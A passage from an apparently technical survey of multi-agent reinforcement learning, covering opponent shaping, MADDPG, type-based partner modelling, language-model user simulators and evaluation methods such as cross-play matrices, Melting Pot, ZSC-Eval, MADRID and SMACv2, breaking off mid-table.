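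*COLA* (2022) calls such behaviour "arrogant", because LOLA agents assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's instability to the same cause. *LOQA* explains that the 2018 paper's remedy combines LOLA with look-ahead, a more stable variant that predicts the opponent's step but does not try to influence it. In the market, two look-ahead agents return to 4 crates each.

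COLA instead makes the two agents' assumptions consistent. Each agent's update $f_i$ has to be the best small step given the other's actual update:

$$f_1 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2)$$

In the market with $\eta = 0.5$, the solution is $f_1 = 4 - x$ and $f_2 = 4 - y$, so both agents again settle at 4 crates. This is partly luck, because with $\eta = 0.1$ they settle at about 4.11. Consistency alone therefore does not always restore the equilibrium, and it doesn't help against an agent that learns in some other way.

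### Influencing others without differentiating through their learning

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the prediction of a learning step with a simpler assumption, that the opponent favours actions with a higher expected return for itself. The method works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the resulting formula for any number of agents:

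$$A_i^*(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) = A_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_i(s_k, \mathbf{a}_k)\Big) A_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

The inner sum is positive if things have recently gone well for agent $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose agent $i$ loses 1 point by helping and the other agent gains 2, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the inner sum is 1, the adjusted advantage of helping is −1 + 0.9 · 1 · 2 = 0.8, so agent $i$ learns to help. If the sum is −1, the adjusted advantage is −2.8, and it learns not to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

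The method fits into PPO and can handle partial observability. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. The method still needs an estimate of every other agent's advantages, and therefore some knowledge of their rewards. It also assumes that others respond to incentives, which can be false. If the partner in the example follows a fixed script, the agent loses 1 point by helping and gets nothing back, but the formula can still reward helping.

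In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train an agent that chooses its actions from long histories of play, in which it can observe how the others change as they learn. The gradient takes into account that the others learn by trial and error from noisy experience, and is unbiased without the higher derivatives that LOLA uses. The method needs no formula for the opponent's learning and no access to the other agents' networks. But the agent can only learn to recognise the kinds of learning that occur in its training, so an opponent that learns much faster, or doesn't learn at all, could still mislead it.

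### Knowing the others' policies during training

MADDPG, introduced by Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, uses the other agents' current policies but does not predict how those agents will learn. Each agent has its own critic, $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which receives the actions of all $N$ agents and additional information $\mathbf{x}$, such as every agent's observations. Because the critics are separate, the agents can have conflicting rewards.

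A critic that follows only one agent goes out of date as the others learn. Once the state and all the actions are known, however, the policies no longer affect the next state:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$$

This makes a single step predictable, but the critic has to estimate the return over all later steps, which do depend on the policies. Its training target therefore includes the action that each policy $\mu_j$ would take next:

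$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j(o_j')$$

Lowe and colleagues relax this requirement by having each agent learn an approximate policy $\hat\mu_j$ for every other agent $j$. The agent fits $\hat\mu_j$ by maximizing the probability of the actions it has seen agent $j$ take, plus a small entropy bonus. The critic then uses $\hat\mu_j$ in place of $\mu_j$. The agent no longer has to be given the others' policies, but it still needs their observations and actions during training.

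"Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments" tested MADDPG in a game where a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to visit. Agents trained with approximations of each other's policies succeeded as often as those trained with the true policies, and didn't learn much more slowly, even though the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate. MADDPG's listener reached the right landmark 84% of the time, compared with 32% for DDPG, the same algorithm without the centralised critic.

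A poor model can do little harm here because it affects only the critic's guess about future actions, while the rewards in the training data come from what the listener really did. Errors can still build up over time. If replacing the real next actions with predicted ones changes the true value by at most $\delta$ at any step, the critic's total error is at most $\gamma\delta/(1 - \gamma)$, or $19\delta$ with the discount factor of 0.95 that Lowe and colleagues used. One simple game is not enough to establish how inaccurate a model can be before training suffers.

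Even a perfect model of the current partners would not prepare an agent for different ones. To make policies less dependent on particular opponents, Lowe and colleagues also trained several sub-policies for each agent and picked one at random in every episode. They used three sub-policies in a game where one side keeps the other away from a target, and two in a predator-prey game. Agents with several sub-policies did better than agents with one when the two types played each other.

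The test provides little evidence about how agents perform with new teammates. To speed up training, Lowe and colleagues made all cooperating agents use matching sub-policies in each episode, so each sub-policy always had the same teammates, although opponents varied between episodes. MADDPG's deployed actors also contain no model of the other agents, so they have nothing to update when an unfamiliar agent behaves unexpectedly.

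### Choosing from a list of possible behaviours

Type-based reasoning lets an agent revise its model while it plays. The developer writes or generates a list of types, each a complete rule for how another agent might behave. The agent begins with a probability for each type, raises the probability of those that predicted the other agent's actions well, and plans against the result. Let $\pi_k(a \mid H)$ be the probability that type $k$ takes action $a$ after history $H$. With prior probability $P(k)$, the belief after $t$ rounds is

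$$\Pr(k \mid H_t) = \frac{P(k) \prod_{m<t} \pi_k(a_m \mid H_m)}{\sum_{l} P(l) \prod_{m<t} \pi_l(a_m \mid H_m)}$$

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses an algorithm that combines these beliefs with planning. The algorithm evaluates how each possible action could affect the game and what the other agent's reply would reveal about that agent's type. It requires no joint training, so an agent using it can start playing with an unfamiliar agent immediately.

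An agent that chooses among a list of possible types for another agent will provably come to predict its behaviour as accurately as desired, if the other agent keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type starts with a positive probability. The agent may still never learn which type it faces. Suppose a partner starts by cooperating, but each time the agent defects, there is some chance that the partner will defect forever. That chance is 10% for one type of partner and 50% for another. Once the partner has started to defect forever, the two types behave identically, so the agent predicts every move correctly without being sure which type it is playing with.

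The guarantee says nothing about a partner that is missing from the list. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it chooses the same side as its partner. Its list contains type A, which plays left 90% of the time, and type B, which plays left 20% of the time, and it considers them equally likely. The real partner strictly alternates. After ten rounds, with five moves to each side, the probability of B is

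$$\frac{0.2^5 \cdot 0.8^5}{0.2^5 \cdot 0.8^5 + 0.9^5 \cdot 0.1^5} = \frac{0.16^5}{0.16^5 + 0.09^5} \approx 0.947$$

The agent is about 95% sure of B, so it expects its partner to play right about three quarters of the time. It always plays right from then on and matches half the time. It could have matched every time by choosing the side its partner had not just played. More evidence makes the agent more confident but doesn't improve its predictions. After 20 rounds, it is 99.7% sure of B and still matches half the time.

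The first ten rounds can go even worse. If the partner starts with left, each left makes type A look more likely and each right makes type B look more likely. The agent therefore keeps expecting the partner to repeat its last move, and matches in only two of the ten rounds, while an agent choosing at random would average five.

Albrecht and colleagues examine a rule that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them, but it doesn't solve this problem. The rule is useful when a partner switches between types. Suppose one type always plays left and the other always plays right. Once the partner has played both, both products are zero and the standard belief is undefined, but the sums remain positive. However, the rule can also converge to the wrong probabilities. If the partner always plays left, and the list contains that type and one that plays each side half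 the time, the correct type ends up with a probability of only two thirds. With the alternating partner, types A and B both have a sum of 5 after ten rounds, so the agent cannot choose between them and still matches the partner half the time.

An incorrect type is not always harmful. Albrecht and colleagues show that an agent can still complete its task optimally if the game it expects and the real one are related by probabilistic bisimulation. Roughly, each situation in one game corresponds to a situation in the other, and corresponding situations lead to corresponding outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose an agent expects its partner to reach a door by the left-hand corridor, but the partner uses the right-hand one. The mistake does no harm if the corridors are equally long and the choice doesn't affect anything else. The alternating partner does not meet this condition, because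 its next move depends on its last one and affects the agent's reward.

Albrecht and colleagues also give the agent a statistical test for checking its types during play. If type B were correct, five or more lefts in ten rounds would occur only 3.3% of the time, so the agent has reason to doubt B even while it believes B is far more likely than A. The test can combine several features of the partner's behaviour, which is necessary because a wrong type can match the partner on one feature but not another. If the list also contained a type that plays left half the time, for example, the number of lefts would look normal for that type, but nine changes of side in a row would have a probability of only 0.2%. In their experiments, the test was accurate and required little computation.

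An agent that has rejected every type on its list still has no better one, so it could fall back on a cautious policy or try to learn a new type while it plays. Adding a type that alternates would solve this particular problem, because the agent would be more than 99.9% sure of it after ten rounds, but a developer has to think of that type first. Albrecht and colleagues found that the initial probabilities can also have a significant effect on long-term payoffs, and that the size of this effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

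### Inferring the others from local observations

Their analysis assumes that every agent can see the state and all past actions. Agents in a Dec-POMDP have only their local histories, so they often do not know what a partner has just done. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found relatively little research on learning models of others' behaviour under these conditions. Most of it dealt with games such as poker, and it often assumed that developers knew the task well enough to work out how likely each observation was.

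Papoudakis and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use privileged information only to train the model. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns the agent's local history into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. During training, a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the other agents' current observations and actions from $z_t$. In a simplified form, the two networks minimise

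$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D_o(z_t) - o_{-i,t} \rVert^2 - \log D_a(a_{-i,t} \mid z_t), \qquad z_t = f(h_{i,t})$$

Here $D_o$ and $D_a$ are the decoder's reconstructions of the other agents' observations $o_{-i,t}$ and actions $a_{-i,t}$. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the agent's own observation. The decoder isn't needed after training, so the deployed agent uses only local information. The encoder can use what the agent saw earlier, unlike the one Lee and colleagues trained to reconstruct the state from the current observation.

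Suppose an agent briefly saw its partner walk left before losing sight of it, and the partner now guards either the left or the right door. A policy without memory would have to guess which door, but the encoder can store the direction in $z_t$. If the agent never saw its partner move, $z_t$ can only reflect how often the training partners guarded each door.

The model also depends on the training partners because it learns only the distinctions that help reconstruct their behaviour. If every training partner stays at one door, a brief sighting is enough to predict where it will be for the rest of the episode. A stranger that changes doors halfway through could mislead the agent, much as the alternating partner misled the agent with two types. A developer has no written list to inspect, so it is harder to see which behaviours are missing. Training also needs a record of what the other agents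 observed and did, which a simulator can easily supply but people usually cannot.

### When the training partner is a language model

Developers who train language models to negotiate or serve customers often use a second language model to simulate the person. The agent learns by interacting with this simulator, which is a model of people in general. If the simulator behaves unlike real people, the agent can learn to exploit its errors.

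Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe one such failure, which they call simulator collapse, in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* and develop a theoretical account of it. A language model used as a simulator tends to give the same few typical responses, partly because its training on human ratings rewarded familiar-sounding text. An agent trained with it overfits to narrow strategies that work on those responses and does poorly with unfamiliar simulators and real people.

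A small example shows how it can happen. Suppose half of real users respond only to facts and half only to personal stories. Using both persuades 70% of either group. If the simulator plays a user who likes stories 95% of the time, an agent that tells only stories succeeds in 95% of training conversations but only 50% of real ones. Let $q$ be the share of simulated users who like stories. Training favours the narrow strategy over the mixed one when

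$$q > 0.7$$

so the simulator doesn't have to give the same response every time to cause the problem. A simulator that played both kinds of user equally often would lead the agent to use both approaches, which would succeed 70% of the time with real users.

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, verbalized sampling, leaves the simulator's network unchanged. The simulator lists several possible responses with a probability for each, and the software draws one. This produces responses that the model would rarely give if asked for only one. The second, co-training, trains the agent together with a population of simulators that also learn, so the agent cannot rely on the behavior of any single simulator.

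They tested both remedies on a charity persuasion task, the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and CooperBench, a benchmark for cooperation. Compared with training on a single simulator, verbalized sampling improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. These are the largest gains, so typical ones may be smaller. A study with real users found similar improvements. Both remedies also preserved a variety of strategies that training on one simulator eliminated.

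*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows the same problem in a comparison that varied only the randomness of the simulator's answers. An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulator (temperature 0.1) earned higher rewards and learned faster than one trained at temperature 1.0. But when a different language model played the user, the first agent's performance rose and then fell as training continued, while the second agent's held up. A developer who looked only at training rewards would have chosen the wrong agent. *LOGIGEN* describes higher temperature as only an initial step.

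Variety can also come from simulating people who reason in different ways. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), some agents learned to present evidence to listeners who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, while others trained with a mixture that included listeners who reasoned differently. The agents trained on the mixture changed listeners' beliefs more on new cases. They seemed to have learned to use weak evidence more carefully and to anticipate counterarguments. Belief change in simulated listeners is only indirect evidence about people.

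The quality of the simulator matters as well as its variety. *MIMESIS* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 as the simulated user with a smaller model trained specifically for the role. Agents trained with the smaller model scored higher on average with each of the nine models that played the user in testing. With GPT-5.6 as the user, for example, the average score rose from 26.85 to 31.10. The tests included three environments the agents had not trained in. But all nine test users were language models, and they may share mistakes about how people behave.

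Comparisons with people suggest that simulators share some mistakes. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University study in which 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Compared with these people, the 31 simulators tested were too cooperative and too similar in style. About 15% of the human customers' turns were polite, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Customer-service agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Training an agent with several such simulators would expose it to more varied customers, but might still not expose it to an impatient one.

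In a second study described in the same article, Liang Chen analysed 2,790 conversations in which an AI agent tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to real people. Customers who didn't buy resisted in 25.1% of their replies, but simulators playing them resisted in only 13.5%. The real customers considered the offer in 21.9% of replies, compared with 40.1% for the simulated ones. An agent trained with these simulators could learn to keep pressing for a sale, because simulated customers ask about the price when real ones have lost interest. Telling the simulators that they could leave the conversation reduced the overall bias to a fifth of its original size, but it also made them more resistant when playing customers who had bought the service.

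## How can these failures be found before deployment?

A test exposes these failures only if it changes something that the policy relies on. For example, a simulated customer that never loses patience cannot show how an agent will treat an impatient one. Developers have to replace agents' partners to find out whether the agents depend on familiar ones, and withhold the global state or certain observations to find out whether they depend on that information.

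### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix is the grid that shows how every run of a method scores with every other run. Each pair of runs needs many episodes, and if the two players have different roles, it should play both ways round. Suppose three runs produce these scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Run 2** | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Run 3** | 2 | 2 | 10 |

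The self-play score is 10. The cross-play score and the relative gap are

$$\mathrm{XP} = \frac{10 + 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2}{6} \approx 4.67, \qquad \frac{10 - 4.67}{10} \approx 53\%$$

Runs 1 and 2 learned compatible conventions and run 3 learned a different one, so a new pair will do either perfectly or badly. No pair scored near the mean of 4.67. If all six off-diagonal scores were 4.67, the mean and the gap would be unchanged, but every partner would be mediocre. Developers should therefore look at the whole matrix, with compatible runs placed next to each other so that the groups appear as blocks.

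Average scores hide such groups in practice too. When Muglich and colleagues paired their ordinary IPPO agents in OvercookedV2, each pair was either highly compatible or incompatible.

*OvercookedV2* distinguishes three causes of low cross-play scores: poor training, brittle policies that fail in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions. Poor training usually also lowers the self-play scores on the matrix's diagonal. The matrix alone cannot separate the other two causes, since run 3 might have its own convention or might fail because its partner's moves lead to unfamiliar situations. Extra training from saved game states can help tell them apart. If run 3's scores with the other runs then rise, unfamiliar situations were at least part of the problem.

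Three runs are also too few. Suppose two thirds of all runs settle on the convention of runs 1 and 2, and the rest on that of run 3. The probability that three runs all agree is

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^3 = \tfrac13$$

so one time in three the matrix would show no gap at all. With ten runs, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

Agents may still fail with people even if a large matrix has no gap, because runs of one method may share habits. Suppose the corridor robots' software breaks ties between equally good options by picking the first one on its list, and "left" comes first. Every run learns to swerve left, so every pair passes safely, but all of them crash into a person who keeps right. A real example is the self-play Hanabi agent that did well with other runs of its own method but badly with people.

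### Partners kept out of training

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduces a set of tests that pair trained agents with partners and opponents they never met in training. Developers can train agents in any of 21 environments for as long as they like. The tests then place those agents in the same environments with an unfamiliar "background population". Each pairing of an environment with a background population is a scenario, and Melting Pot initially had about 85 of them. The games have between two and sixteen players and range from pure competition to pure cooperation.

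The score is the average return of the agents being tested, without the background agents. If $F$ is the set of positions that the tested agents fill, and $m$ is their number, it is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in F} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

When the tested agents are in the majority, the scenario tests whether they still cooperate with a few unfamiliar agents present. When they are in the minority, it usually tests whether an agent can adopt the others' conventions without further training. Some scenarios have no background agents and fill every position with copies of one trained agent, which exposes teams that depend on a fixed division of labour. In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly with copies of itself, because some agents had learned specialised roles that depended on others to do the rest of the work.

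Leibo and colleagues also trained the background agents with reinforcement learning, using rewards that produce particular habits. In Clean Up, for example, players earn points by picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One background agent cleans only when others are cleaning.

The tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. Some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as agents that each maximised their own. In two of the games, however, the group-reward agents scored close to random play in the tests, because they had trained only with cooperative partners and the background agents exploited them. But in Clean Up, only group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random.

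A low test score can have causes other than unfamiliar agents. In the cooking games, no agent did better than random even in training, so those tests could not measure how well skills carried over. Leibo and colleagues also trained agents directly on each scenario to estimate the best achievable score, but these agents sometimes did worse than the agents being tested.

Melting Pot can also detect policies that rely on other players' rewards or observations. Developers may give agents this information during training, but the tests do not supply it, so a policy that needs it will do badly. However, the background agents are only a small sample of the unfamiliar agents a policy could meet. The scenarios are also public, so developers who keep adjusting a method until its score rises could fit it to these background agents, even if their own agents never train with them.

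### Which partners belong in the test?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, offer a systematic way to choose test partners for cooperative games. They start by generating many candidates. Each candidate receives the game's reward $r$ plus bonuses or penalties for certain events:

$$r_w(s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + w \cdot \phi(s, \mathbf{a})$$

Here $\phi$ records which events occurred, and the weights $w$ set the candidate's preferences. In Overcooked, one candidate might be rewarded for fetching onions and another for serving soup. The candidate trains with a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward and learns an approximate best response to the candidate.

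The next step is to select a varied subset. Two candidates can behave differently but require the same response. If one cook always stands still in the left corner and another in the right, for example, the best response to either may be to do all the work alone. The method therefore compares the best responses instead of the candidates. It counts how often each event occurs in a best response's games, puts these counts in a vector $v_i$, and looks for the subset with the largest determinant of the matrix

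$$K_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$$

For two vectors of length 1 with dot product $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. It is 0 if the two best responses behave identically and 1 if they have no events in common. The final set also includes less skilled versions of the selected partners, saved earlier in training.

The score for agent $\pi$ with partner $\pi_w$ is its return as a share of what the best response achieves:

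$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)}$$

An agent might earn 30 points with a clumsy partner, when the most anyone could earn with that partner is 40, and 100 points with a skilled partner, when the most is 200. Its raw score is higher with the skilled partner, but it earns a larger share of the possible points with the clumsy one (0.75 versus 0.5). The overall score averages the middle half of these shares, so a few extreme partners have little influence on it.

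To check the method, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents played Overcooked with people, and compared that ranking with the rankings from three kinds of test partner. The table shows the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
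| Networks that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods in first and fourth place were swapped between the people's ranking and the self-play partners' ranking, so a developer who relied on the self-play partners would have picked the wrong method. Ordinary self-play came last of the five methods in every ranking.

These correlations are coarse because they cover only five methods, so swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90. Two kitchens are also too few to establish that ZSC-Eval predicts human results in general. But the comparison shows that the choice of test partners can determine which method appears best.

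The method also showed that the tested agents achieved a smaller share of the possible score with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, a weakness that raw scores could hide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the events and that their list may not cover the partners met in deployment. For example, if no event involves leaving plates on counters, the test may not include a partner who does this.

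### Searching for damaging situations

A trained adversary can find weaknesses by changing its own behaviour, as in the tests of exploitability. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method, MADRID, that searches for situations a policy handles badly. The researchers tested it on TiZero, a leading football program that had trained for 45 days. In simulated eleven-a-side matches, TiZero controls every player on its team except the goalkeeper.

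MADRID needs a way to tell a bad decision from a hopeless position. For each starting position $\theta$, it compares the target policy $\pi_T$ with a reference policy $\pi_R$:

$$\text{regret}_\theta = V_\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Regret is the reference team's result against TiZero minus TiZero's result against itself, where a goal counts 1, a conceded goal −1 and no goal 0. Both teams start in the same position against the same opponent, so positive regret means that TiZero could have done better. True regret would use the best possible policy, which nobody has, so MADRID estimates a lower bound. Samvelyan and colleagues' reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs that come with the game.

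The search works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and fill some of them with random positions for each reference policy.
2. Pick a stored position and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Play 128 steps from the new position, repeat this four times with each team, and calculate the average regret.
4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the position already there. Return to step 2.

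Keeping one position per cell forces the search to find problems all over the pitch instead of many versions of the same one.

In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference team scored against TiZero about 70% of the time within 128 steps, a small part of a full 3,000-step game. In some positions, TiZero's players shot at their own goal. They also passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and failed to tackle an opponent who walked slowly past three defenders with the ball. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that several of these weaknesses were previously unknown.

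Ordinary tests would probably have missed these failures. From random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than every reference policy. The 90% figure therefore shows what a targeted search can find, not how often TiZero plays badly in a match, where some of the positions found might never occur.

Luck also affects which positions the search stores, because it keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four repetitions. Some of those estimates will be too high, which developers can correct by replaying the stored positions many more times. Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the whole team at once, so their results do not show how TiZero's players would cope with one unfamiliar teammate.

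### Taking information away

Developers can test whether agents need a piece of information in two ways. Removing it from a trained policy shows whether that policy depends on it, while training a new policy without it shows whether the task can be solved without it. A policy can depend on information that the task doesn't require. For example, a robot trained with a rear camera might crash when the camera is covered, even though a robot trained without one learns to turn around and look.

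In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues used the second approach on the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. They trained policies that received only the agent's identity number and the time step, with no information about allies or enemies, although the training process still had access to the global state. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies with normal observations. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX learned a good policy from these two inputs on all but four maps.

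This is possible because each original map always starts with the same units in the same places. If nothing in a game is random, some fixed sequence of actions is always optimal, and agents can memorise it. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's return from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average estimate on all but one of the maps they analysed. A high score on these maps is therefore weak evidence that agents can coordinate using what they see.

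SMACv2, the redesigned benchmark, randomises unit types and starting positions and uses more realistic sight and attack ranges. Policies that received only the agent's identity number and the time step could not learn to play well on any of the new maps.

Randomness doesn't guarantee that agents need one another's information, because each agent might still see everything it needs. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that affects how another should act and that the other cannot work out for itself. So they added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. The others may be unable to see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. MAPPO and QMIX struggled to reach even modest win rates when agents could never see enemies that a teammate had spotted first, but came close to solving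 some of the maps when agents always could.

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked because extra training had removed much of the cross-play gap in the original version. OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see, can place the cooks at random, and shows the recipe only to a cook who stands near a display. The new kitchens test three ways of sharing that information. In Grounded Coordination, a cook can press a button, at a small penalty, to reveal the recipe. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct and have to develop a code as they play. In Demo Cook, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other uses.

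Gessler and colleagues again trained agents from saved game states to check that practice alone would no longer be enough. After ordinary training, agents scored roughly 145 to 195 with their training partners. The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training | With saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 |
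| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 |

Scores below zero mean penalties, such as those for delivering the wrong dish, outweighed the successful deliveries. In five of the six kitchens, practice made little difference compared with the size of the gap. In the sixth, Demo Cook Simple, practice closed more than half of the gap. Demo Cook Simple is also the only OvercookedV2 kitchen in which Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE, so a method could score well there partly by handling unfamiliar situations better rather than communicating better.

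### An audit of 37 scenarios

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) examines what trained agents rely on in widely used benchmarks. It follows the same researchers' Prediction Game, in which agents scored well without any observations. The paper trains IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios, with and without memory, using ten random seeds.

The simplest test compares the returns of agents with memory and agents without it:

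$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{memoryless}})$$

Memory counts as helpful if this difference is significantly greater than zero across matched pairs of runs and the agents with memory use their history to choose actions.

Measuring how agents use their history and respond to one another requires a quantity from information theory. The conditional mutual information $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$. It is zero if $X$ adds nothing. In the notation used for local histories, the four main measures are

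$$\text{history use} = I(m_{i,t};\, a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$$

$$\text{private information flow} = I(h_{i,t};\, a_{j,t} \mid h_{j,t})$$

$$\text{same-moment coupling} = I(a_{i,t};\, a_{j,t} \mid o_{i,t}, o_{j,t})$$

$$\text{directed influence} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{i,t-1};\, a_{j,t} \mid \tau_{j,t-1})$$

History use measures how much an agent's memory $m_{i,t}$ helps predict its action once its current observation is known. Private information flow measures whether agent $i$'s history helps predict agent $j$'s action beyond what can be predicted from $j$'s own history. Same-moment coupling is high if two agents' simultaneous actions are more correlated than their observations explain, for example when both remember an earlier signal and turn the same way. Directed influence measures whether one agent's past helps predict what another does next. $\tau_{i,t-1}$ is agent $i$'s history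 through its last action, excluding the newest observation, and $T$ is the length of the episode. Each measure is divided by the uncertainty about the action that remains without the extra information, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Estimates from limited data can be above zero even when there is no relationship. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within every episode and recalculated the measures. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each action but removes its connection to earlier events and to the other agents' actions. They counted a relationship as present only if its measured value on the real data exceeded the average on the shuffled data. For each scenario, they took the highest value across agents, then across training methods.

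The table shows the number of scenarios in which memory helped or a measure was present. MPE is a set of simple movement and communication games, and SMAX is a StarCraft-style game.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
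| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Agents used their history to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved their returns in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on popular benchmarks often does not require the reasoning that makes a Dec-POMDP hard. MPE was the only benchmark where every scenario met all the criteria.

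Agents with memory may have shown no advantage in 21 scenarios because their networks were harder to train. In Asymmetric Advantages, an original Overcooked kitchen where both players see everything, agents with memory typically scored 220 points less than agents without it. Memory should not be harmful there, so training must have gone worse. Tessera and colleagues also say that their methods failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi. The missing advantage therefore doesn't prove that those tasks can be solved equally well without memory.

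An advantage for policies with memory also doesn't prove that they use past observations. On the original StarCraft maps, policies could do well with little more than the current timestep as input, and a network with memory can count steps. Memory could help in some SMAX scenarios partly because it lets the network track time.

The figure for private information flow needs even more care. If each agent chooses its action from its own local history alone, a teammate's history cannot improve the prediction of that action once the agent's own history is known exactly, so the true value of $I(h_{i,t}; a_{j,t} \mid h_{j,t})$ is zero. Estimates can still be positive because they do not fully account for what agent $j$'s own history reveals. Positive estimates are best read as a sign that the agents' histories and actions are related. The measure still seems to capture a real difference between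 environments, since it was present in one of five original Overcooked kitchens but in nine of eleven in OvercookedV2, which deliberately hides information from one cook.

The rule for counting a measure as present is also lenient. Even if a measure were truly absent, its estimate would exceed the shuffled average about half the time, and each scenario had several chances to pass. A result of "absent" is therefore stronger evidence than a result of "present".

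Tessera and colleagues also note that their measures describe the policies these particular algorithms learned, so a better algorithm might behave differently in the same scenario. They add that the measures show dependence but not causation. If two robots both turn after ten steps because they are counting, one robot's action predicts the other's, although neither is reacting to the other.

The measures do not test generalisation directly either. In a small experiment, Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of memoryless agents in two MPE games. The agents whose actions depended more on their current observations lost more of their performance. Agents that largely ignore their observations may therefore cope well with a faulty sensor, yet fail when a partner changes its behaviour.

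### Which test catches which failure

None of these tests is designed to detect a misleading training signal. If training with a flawed critic has discouraged a team from gathering information, the team can still score the same with every partner, and removing an observation it never uses changes nothing. Developers can look for this failure by retraining the team with a history-state critic and changing nothing else. If the new team gathers more information and earns more reward, the old critic is a likely cause. The comparison is not conclusive, because the new critic may just be easier to learn from.

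| Test | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
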